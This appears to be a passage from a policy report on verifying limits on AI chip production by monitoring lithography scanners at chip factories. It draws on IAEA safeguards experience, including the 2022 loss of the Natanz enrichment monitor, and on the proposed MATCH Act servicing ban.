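A wafer counter would not require much trust in the vendor or the chip maker. The inspectorate would need the vendor's drawings, and would probably need to examine the machine itself, to be sure that wafers could not enter through a service hatch. It would not need the chip maker's recipes. The exact time of each pass would reveal the scanner's speed and breakdowns, but sending only a daily total would hide most of this information.

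Installing the sensors is the greater difficulty. A badly placed sensor could shed particles or add heat and vibration, which could upset the scanner's precision. Baker warns that directly inspecting chip-making machines might disrupt operations and raise stronger concerns about sensitive information. The vendor might also refuse to guarantee a machine with somebody else's equipment inside it. Optical counters, power meters, enclosures and signing electronics already exist, but someone would still have to combine them and prove that the result did not affect the chips.

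### A one-way copy of the factory signal

A scanner sends data about its work to the factory's central computer, or host. Chip-making machines commonly do this through a set of industry standards called SECS/GEM, whose messages can show, for example, that a wafer has started or finished processing. An inspectorate could put a branching box like EDAS on this connection to make a signed, one-way copy of each message.

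The copy could provide much more information than a wafer counter. It might show which recipe the scanner used, which lot each wafer belonged to and perhaps which mask was in place. If the chip maker later edited its production records, they would no longer match the inspectorate's copy.

But the inspectorate would have to trust both the vendor's software, which generates the messages, and the chip maker's host, which can set which events a machine reports under these standards. If the chip maker switched off the relevant reports for an hour, the box's copy of the traffic would show no sign of the wafers processed in that hour. EDAS had a similar weakness at Springfields, where it received only the weights that the plant's system requested. An agreement could require certain reports to stay on, and the box could check for commands from the host to turn them off, which travel along the same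 connection. The box would also need to detect any attempt to bypass it.

Recipe names, lot numbers and timings would let a reader reconstruct much of how the fab runs. If both sides had checked the box's software, it could discard sensitive details before signing, but the inspectorate could then never recover them in a dispute. Alternatively, the full messages could stay at the fab in encrypted storage that neither side could open alone.

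Judging by the EDAS trial, passively copying the messages should hardly disturb production, but a fab would want proof that a broken branching box could not interrupt the connection. The messaging standards, network taps and a tested prototype of the branching box already exist. The inspectorate would still need an agreed list of messages, software to interpret them and, for each scanner model, evidence that they mean what the vendor claims.

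### Data placed in the inspectorate's custody

The design that requires the least of the scanner is modeled on Georges Besse II. The vendor's scanner logs, the chip maker's production records or both would go immediately, over a one-way link, to a server that only the inspectorate controlled. Inspectors would then arrive unannounced to compare the data on the server with activity on the factory floor.

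Arms control offers a precedent for handing over this kind of data. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991 and in force from 1994, the United States and Russia shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests. Scher and colleagues cite this as a model for monitoring data centres, and note that each side also had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret the data. A scanner agreement would need a similar rule, since outsiders could make little use of a log full of the vendor's internal codes.

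Together, the two companies' data would show what each scanner exposed, which product the wafers became and how many the chip maker scrapped. Neither of the other designs could show as much. But the inspectorate would have to trust the companies about everything that happened before the data reached its server, as it does with Orano at Georges Besse II.

During a visit, inspectors could choose a scanner, note which lot was on it, watch its wafer count rise and check that the server showed the same lot and count. If one of a fab's 20 scanners constantly sent false data and inspectors checked five at random on each visit, they would have a 25 percent chance of checking that scanner on any one visit and a 94 percent chance of checking it at least once in ten visits. This assumes that they would recognise the falsification and that nobody could correct the data while they were changing into cleanroom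 suits.

This arrangement would expose the most secrets, because production records could reveal yields, customers and the order of process steps. The inspectorate could keep its server inside the fab and let software send out only totals and warnings, though its analysts would then have less data to investigate. The scanner would run as before, and the main interruptions would come from the visits. Logs, servers and one-way links already exist, but neither company has a duty to supply the data, and there is no known equivalent of Inspector Studio for a fab.

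### An illustrative wafer balance

Suppose the inspectorate has a trustworthy count from one scanner. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and an "exposure" means one wafer receiving one pattern. A scanner that makes 200 exposures an hour and runs 85 percent of the time makes

200 × 24 × 0.85 = 4,080 exposures a day

If every finished wafer needs 20 exposures, all on this scanner, 4,080 exposures a day are enough for 204 wafers. The chip maker declares 190 wafers, which would need 3,800 exposures. The remaining 280 exposures would be enough for 14 more wafers. At about 60 very large AI chips per wafer, the difference is about 840 chips a day, or roughly 300,000 a year, including defective ones.

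Inspectors would probably miss this gap if they knew only how many scanners the fab had and how fast each could run, the kind of information Wasil and colleagues suggest using to limit estimates of output. The chip maker could say the scanner had run 79 percent of the time instead of 85, a difference of only 1.4 hours a day.

Even with a perfect count, there could be an innocent explanation. The chip maker may have reworked some badly printed wafers. It may have printed test wafers to check the machine, and some products may need more layers than others. These figures would close the gap completely:

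| Use of the scanner | Assumption | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Declared wafers | 190 wafers with 20 exposures each | 3,800 |
| Rework | 3 percent of those exposures repeated | 114 |
| Test wafers | 80 wafers exposed once | 80 |
| Differing layer counts | 86 of the declared wafers need one extra exposure | 86 |
| Total | | 4,080 |

A chip maker hiding 14 wafers could present the same table, so inspectors would have to test each line. They could, for example, compare rework records with the machines that strip resist, count test wafers, or cut open a finished chip to examine its layers. If the true rework rate was 1 percent instead of 3, 76 exposures would be unexplained, enough for nearly four wafers.

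False claims like these do not average out over time as random weighing errors do. After 30 days the gap would be 8,400 exposures, or 420 wafers, and the same false rework rate would still explain the same share of the gap. The disputed exposures are about 7 percent of the total, whereas Garner and Whitaker's random error for an annual uranium balance was 0.005 percent of the feed, though shared errors would make a real balance less precise.

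Unfinished wafers also make the comparison less exact. An advanced wafer can spend weeks or months in a fab, so one day's exposures belong to wafers that will finish on many different days. If the chip maker added 28 half-finished wafers to its stock, each with ten exposures, they would account for all 280 exposures. The operator of an enrichment plant can attribute much less uranium to work in progress, because the reference centrifuge plant holds only about two hours' worth of feed.

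The balance also has to cover every scanner that could print a layer, including DUV machines. If the chip maker made five of each wafer's 20 exposures on an unmonitored scanner, the 4,080 exposures on the monitored scanner would be enough for 272 wafers.

No conservation law fixes the number of exposures per wafer. A scanner's light changes the resist, which the chip maker then removes, so inspectors have no material to weigh at the end, unlike with uranium. The number of exposures depends on the chip's design, whether the fab prints a fine layer with one EUV exposure or several DUV exposures, and how often something goes wrong. The chip maker controls or influences all of these.

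Wafers come closer to a conserved quantity. Until someone cuts them up, the number that enters a fab must equal the number that leaves, plus those scrapped and any increase in the stock inside. Baker's checks on purchases and shipments would cover the wafers entering and leaving, and a scanner counter would help track those inside. To make undeclared chips, a fab would then have to hide extra wafers as well as extra exposures.

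This would still be difficult to enforce at the gate. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF Treaty, which let inspectors monitor the exits of missile factories and check vehicles large enough to hold a missile, but the 14 wafers in the example would fit in one standard carrier, which holds 25. Fabs can also clean and reuse test wafers, so purchases do not exactly match use. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials of chip making are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

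### Identifying the chip

If a fab finishes 204 wafers and declares 14 of them as phone chips, the accounts will balance whether or not the declaration is true. Inspectors cannot identify the chip from exposure counts, so they would need other evidence.

Mask records could make the count more precise. Each pattern on a chip needs a particular mask, and every finished wafer normally needs one good exposure with that mask. The inspectorate could therefore choose one essential mask for a declared AI chip and count only the exposures made with it. Differences in the total number of layers would then not affect the count. With 190 declared wafers and a rework rate of 3 percent, inspectors would expect about 196 exposures. If they found 204, the chip maker would have far fewer ways to explain the difference than it would with a count of all exposures.

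This depends on the mask matching its label. A chip maker could order a duplicate under another name, or put a declared phone-chip label on a mask for an AI chip. Inspectors could register masks, seal their storage boxes and compare each mask's image with an earlier one, much as the cylinder station compares radiation fingerprints. The pattern is among the chip designer's most valuable secrets, so software might report only whether the two images matched. A match would show that nobody had swapped the mask, but not that the original declaration was true.

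Sampling the chips gives more direct evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a small number of randomly selected chips against the intended design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which is about limits on chip research, suggests working with chip manufacturers, who can see much of a chip's design, or having independent experts take finished chips apart. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips easily from their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for matrix multiplication. But manufacturers don't add the memory until they package the chip, so anyone sampling wafers at the fab would have to rely on the circuits.

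The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 14 of 204 wafers carried undeclared AI chips, inspectors who examined one chip from each of ten random wafers would have a 52 percent chance of finding at least one. They would need to check about 30 wafers for a 90 percent chance. They would have to choose from all the fab's wafers, because a chip maker could keep the wafers with undeclared chips out of any batch it selected itself.

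### Control of keys and software updates

Under its rules for shared equipment, the IAEA can approve and install every update and deny the other party access to the equipment unless an inspector is present. A scanner's vendor has to service the machine regularly, and the same software runs the scanner and records what it has done. The engineers best able to keep the scanner working are therefore also well placed to change what it reports. Digital signatures would protect against this only to the extent that someone other than the vendor controlled the keys.

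| Who controls the signing key | What a valid signature would show | How a false record could still get a signature |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | The record came from the chip maker | The chip maker signs it |
| The vendor | The record came from the vendor's software or staff | The vendor signs it, perhaps under pressure from a government |
| The inspectorate, in a sealed module beside the scanner | The module received the record at the stated time | The scanner supplies false data to the module |
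| The vendor and the inspectorate, with one key each | The record came from the vendor's system, and the module received it at the stated time | The scanner's software creates a false record before either party signs |

Signing each record with two keys would protect a log best. The scanner would sign first, and the inspectorate's module would then add the time, a counter number and its own signature. Neither the vendor nor the inspectorate could later produce an altered version alone.

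If an engineer repairs a scanner by replacing the circuit board that holds its key, the inspectorate has to certify a new key and cancel the old one. Otherwise, someone could use the discarded board to sign records as though it were still in the machine. The engineer might not have to wait for an inspector to bring a new board if approved spares were kept under seal at the fab, but the inspectorate would still need to know which board had gone into which scanner.

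Waiting for approval of software updates could be expensive too. On the illustrative figures, a scanner that stood idle for one day would lose 204 finished wafers' worth of exposures. But a vendor that could install anything at any time could also change how the machine counted. A workable procedure might be:

1. The vendor sends an update to the inspectorate before releasing it and explains the changes.
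2. The inspectorate's specialists examine the parts that count, time or report exposures, perhaps at the vendor's offices to protect its code.
3. The inspectorate signs the approved version, and the scanner refuses to start with any version that lacks this signature.
4. The scanner also refuses to go back to an older version, which might contain a known flaw.
5. After installation, inspectors watch a known number of wafers go through and check that the count rises by the same number.

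Baker and colleagues discuss a secure start-up check of this kind for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss protection against reinstalling old versions, and think that the protection in NVIDIA's H100 chip is probably not secure enough against a capable state. This suggests that adding such features to a scanner would not guarantee its security. Urgent fixes would also need an exception. The vendor might install them at once and submit them for review within a few days, while inspectors compared the scanner's data more closely with other evidence.

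Monitoring would be simpler if the most important count, the number of wafers, did not depend on the vendor's software. A sealed wafer counter with its own processor would keep working unchanged through most scanner updates. It would also count any wafers that service engineers ran with the normal log switched off. The inspectorate would control the counter's key and approve its updates, which should be rare. Engineers might still have to remove the counter to reach a broken part, so the parties would need rules on who could remove it, how to record wafers while it was out, and who would reseal it afterwards.

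Rival states would also have to agree on who examines the vendor's code. For AI chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security. A similar group for scanners might include experts from a country trying to build competing machines, so the vendor would have good reason to limit what the group could see.

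## When a state or company cuts off the data

Keys, seals and software approvals help an inspectorate only while it has access, meaning that it can still obtain data and service the instruments that produce them. An inspectorate can own an instrument and authenticate its data but still lose access, because a government can lock the gate or pull out a cable without breaking any code. The IAEA lost its enrichment monitor at Natanz, in Iran, in much this way.

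### The Natanz monitor from 2021 to 2022

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's voluntary measures. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the temporary understanding that followed. The instruments would keep running and inspectors could service them every three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. Iran had promised to hand over the camera recordings if the parties restored the deal, according to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association.

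The IAEA hoped the sealed data would let it recover "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what had happened to the things it was monitoring. Meanwhile, the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) worked for more than 15 months without the IAEA receiving its data.

Leaving the data on site was also risky. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj damaged IAEA equipment and destroyed some of the data. Inspectors installed new cameras there in December, but they could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in between.

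On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board was about to censure Iran for failing to explain uranium found at undeclared sites. Before the vote, Iranian state television announced that the authorities had switched off some of the monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *Iran says it has turned off 2 U.N. watchdog devices*). The same day, Iran wrote to the IAEA asking it to send inspectors for the equipment's removal. Between 9 and 11 June the IAEA took down 27 cameras, the Natanz OLEM and a flow monitor at the Khondab heavy water plant (IAEA, 2022). The equipment was stored at the sites under IAEA seals.

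The IAEA said that, because of the gap at Karaj, it could no longer recover a full record of how many rotor tubes and bellows (two centrifuge parts) Iran had made since February 2021. With the monitors gone, it could also no longer be fully confident that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water it had produced since then. It might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving data if the data stayed under seal and the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks. The deal was not restored in that time, after which the IAEA had said it would need "significantly more stringent" measures.

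### Required and voluntary monitoring

That list of losses does not include enriched uranium because inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, obliges it to account for its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the accounts. The OLEM, the flow monitor and the 27 cameras were covered only by the 2015 deal. Iran's atomic energy spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, relied on this distinction in IRNA's *AEOI spox* (2022), arguing that complaints about the lost monitoring had no legal basis. Iran also said that 80 percent of the IAEA's cameras were ordinary safeguards cameras and would keep running.

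In November 2023 the IAEA (2023) reported that it had last verified the main Natanz enrichment plant on 21 October, and the heavy water plant at Khondab in February 2021. It had lost much more at Khondab than at Natanz, where it no longer had a fast, continuous measurement but still had slower methods.

The IAEA even regained some continuous monitoring. In June 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that it had for the first time installed an enrichment monitoring device at the Fordow plant and another at the pilot plant at Natanz (IAEA, 2023). He did not call them OLEMs, so they may have been a different design. The devices were not part of the 2015 deal, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2023) pointed out, so Iran could not use the deal's collapse as a reason to remove them.

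The IAEA's cameras at Esfahan were less useful. The agency installed them in 2023 in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran withheld the recordings (IAEA, 2023).

### The wider loss of access since June 2025

Iran's binding safeguards agreement did not preserve inspectors' access in wartime. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency stopped verification when the attacks began and decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but this legal position does not get inspectors into a closed plant. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how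 to resume inspections, but in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted verification again.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on the eve of the first attacks. Davenport wrote in 2022 that 43 kilograms of such material would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so this stock would be enough for about ten. Standard practice is to verify such material every 30 days, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). More than 17 such intervals had passed since the first attacks by 13 November 2026, when the IAEA issued its second report after the June 2026 account. The day before the first attack, Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day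 but have never seen it, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian text of the November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). During the autumn, inspectors worked at the Bushehr nuclear power station, but Iran refused them access to the other facilities they had asked to visit. Iran blamed continuing American threats to attack its nuclear sites. Grossi is now urging "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

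### Who could cut off a scanner's data

No inspectorate receives scanner telemetry today, so a similar loss at a chip factory is hypothetical, but more parties could cause one than at an enrichment plant. The possibilities in this table are inferences from how scanners and export controls work.

| Party | How it could end the data | What the inspectorate might still have |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Disconnects the scanner or blocks its messages | The vendor's records of service and parts |
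| Host state | Bans exports of factory data or expels inspectors | The vendor's older records, and its sales abroad |
| Vendor | Ends its service or stops passing on the data | Inspections and the chip maker's records |
| Vendor's home government | Refuses licences for service or software | Inspections and the chip maker's records |
| Another government | Applies its export rules to machines that contain its technology | Inspections and the chip maker's records |

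A sealed wafer counter owned by the inspectorate would keep working during a dispute between the vendor and the chip maker. But it would be no safer from the host state than the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) at Natanz was. It would also need servicing.

### How a servicing ban could end the vendor's view

The MATCH Act, the US bill that would end ASML's servicing of many machines in China, could cause an unintended loss of data. The Senate version would require an American licence for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese facilities, and officials would normally refuse it. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, adds that allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable rules, with a possible extension of up to 90 more days. The House version names five Chinese companies, including SMIC and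 Huawei, and also covers spare parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Metro had said it was already attached to the annual defence bill, but Zhang reported in late November that lawmakers were still trying to include it. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), written after a hearing on 1 December, predicted that Congress would decide within weeks.

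Dutch rules have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and have also restricted sales of the most capable DUV machines since 2023, but they do not stop ASML from servicing machines already there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies may service equipment in Chinese fabs even if they could no longer sell it, while American toolmakers may not service advanced fabs. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government was focused on preventing the MATCH Act from passing. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Netherlands prefers to decide licences case by case.

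Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue for a ban in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They write that DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site. Without a ban, they argue, China could keep its existing machines running indefinitely, and stopping new sales would achieve much less. They accept that ASML would lose revenue, the Dutch would object and China would probably retaliate.

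Opponents reply that a ban would do wide damage for a limited gain. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 percent of the advanced chips made with DUV machines work, compared with the usual 80 percent. Many of the same machines make older chips for cars and consumer electronics. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects a full servicing ban to cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. He shares Fouquet's view that restrictions spur Chinese rivals. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist, thinks one such rival, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably end up with the machines, and that it could hire ASML's local staff and mine the machines' data.

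This debate is about production, but a ban would also affect verification. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs. If each needs maintenance twice a year and ASML does all of it, its engineers make some 680 visits a year, and on each visit they can see whether the machine is still in place and how heavily it has been used. ASML also learns about the machines from orders for parts and requests for software. A ban on "technical services" would end all of this and might also cover remote diagnosis. Even if it didn't, a chip maker that no longer got repairs would have little reason to keep sending data.

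After a cutoff, ASML would lose its data on the machines long before the fab's output stopped. IO+ reports, without giving a source, that yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that one immersion machine can make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year. If an advanced wafer needed about 100 passes, one machine could complete the passes for up to 24,000 wafers in its first year without ASML, and ASML would know very little about them.

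A government that wanted both a ban and the data could license a connection that carried only reports. But the chip maker would have to agree to it, and the vendor's main offer in exchange is service. A negotiated limit on AI chips might therefore have to allow some servicing of machines that export-control advocates would like to see wear out.

### When a lost signal is an alarm

ASML says it can detect when an EUV scanner stops communicating. An inspectorate would then have to decide what the interruption meant, which depends on how often scanners also stop communicating for innocent reasons.

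Suppose one scanner in a hundred is making undeclared chips in a given month. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much an interruption in the data should change an inspector's estimate of the chance that a particular scanner is one of them.

| What happens during the month | Chance if the scanner is honest | Chance if it is not | Resulting probability of undeclared production |
|---|---|---|---|
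| Silent for over an hour | 20% | 90% | 4% |
| Silent for over three days | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Silent for over three days, and the fab refuses inspectors | 0.05% | 40% | 89% |

Short interruptions in the data are so common that they provide almost no evidence of cheating. Long ones are informative only if honest fabs rarely have them. The parties could find out how often they occur by running the system for a trial period before any limit took effect.

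This reasoning is weaker when a political dispute causes the cutoff. If a state expelled inspectors from all its fabs in an argument over sanctions, data would stop coming from every scanner, whether or not it was being misused. Iran's shutdown in June 2022 was also political. It was public and came on the day of a censure vote, so it was weak evidence that Iran was hiding anything at Natanz at that moment, but it did make hiding something afterwards easier.

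The IAEA announced its three-to-four-week limit only once the removal had begun. An agreement on chips could settle the response in advance:

1. The chip maker gives notice of planned maintenance, and inspectors may attend.
2. The instrument keeps recording when the connection fails and sends its signed, numbered records once the link is back. A network fault then leaves no gap.
3. If the records are still missing after three days, inspectors may enter the fab.
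4. If they cannot enter, the inspectorate assumes that the scanner ran at full capacity for the whole period and counts that output against the fab's limit.

Three days is soon enough for inspectors to arrive because advanced wafers take longer than that to finish. Any wafer started during the gap in the data would still be in the building, unfinished.

Under the last rule, inspectors do not have to prove intent. The example scanner in the earlier wafer balance could process 204 wafers a day, so five unexplained days would use up 1,020 wafers of the fab's allowance. An honest chip maker would therefore want to restore the signal quickly. Cutting it would help a dishonest one only if it could make more wafers than the assumed maximum. The rule would not restrain a state that was prepared to abandon the agreement.

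It would also be unfair to a chip maker that had not caused the data to stop. If the US or Dutch government refused ASML a licence to maintain the reporting link, counting 204 wafers a day against a Chinese fab would give China a good reason to leave the agreement. The parties could exempt the link from their export controls, or let the fab accept resident inspectors until the data resumed.
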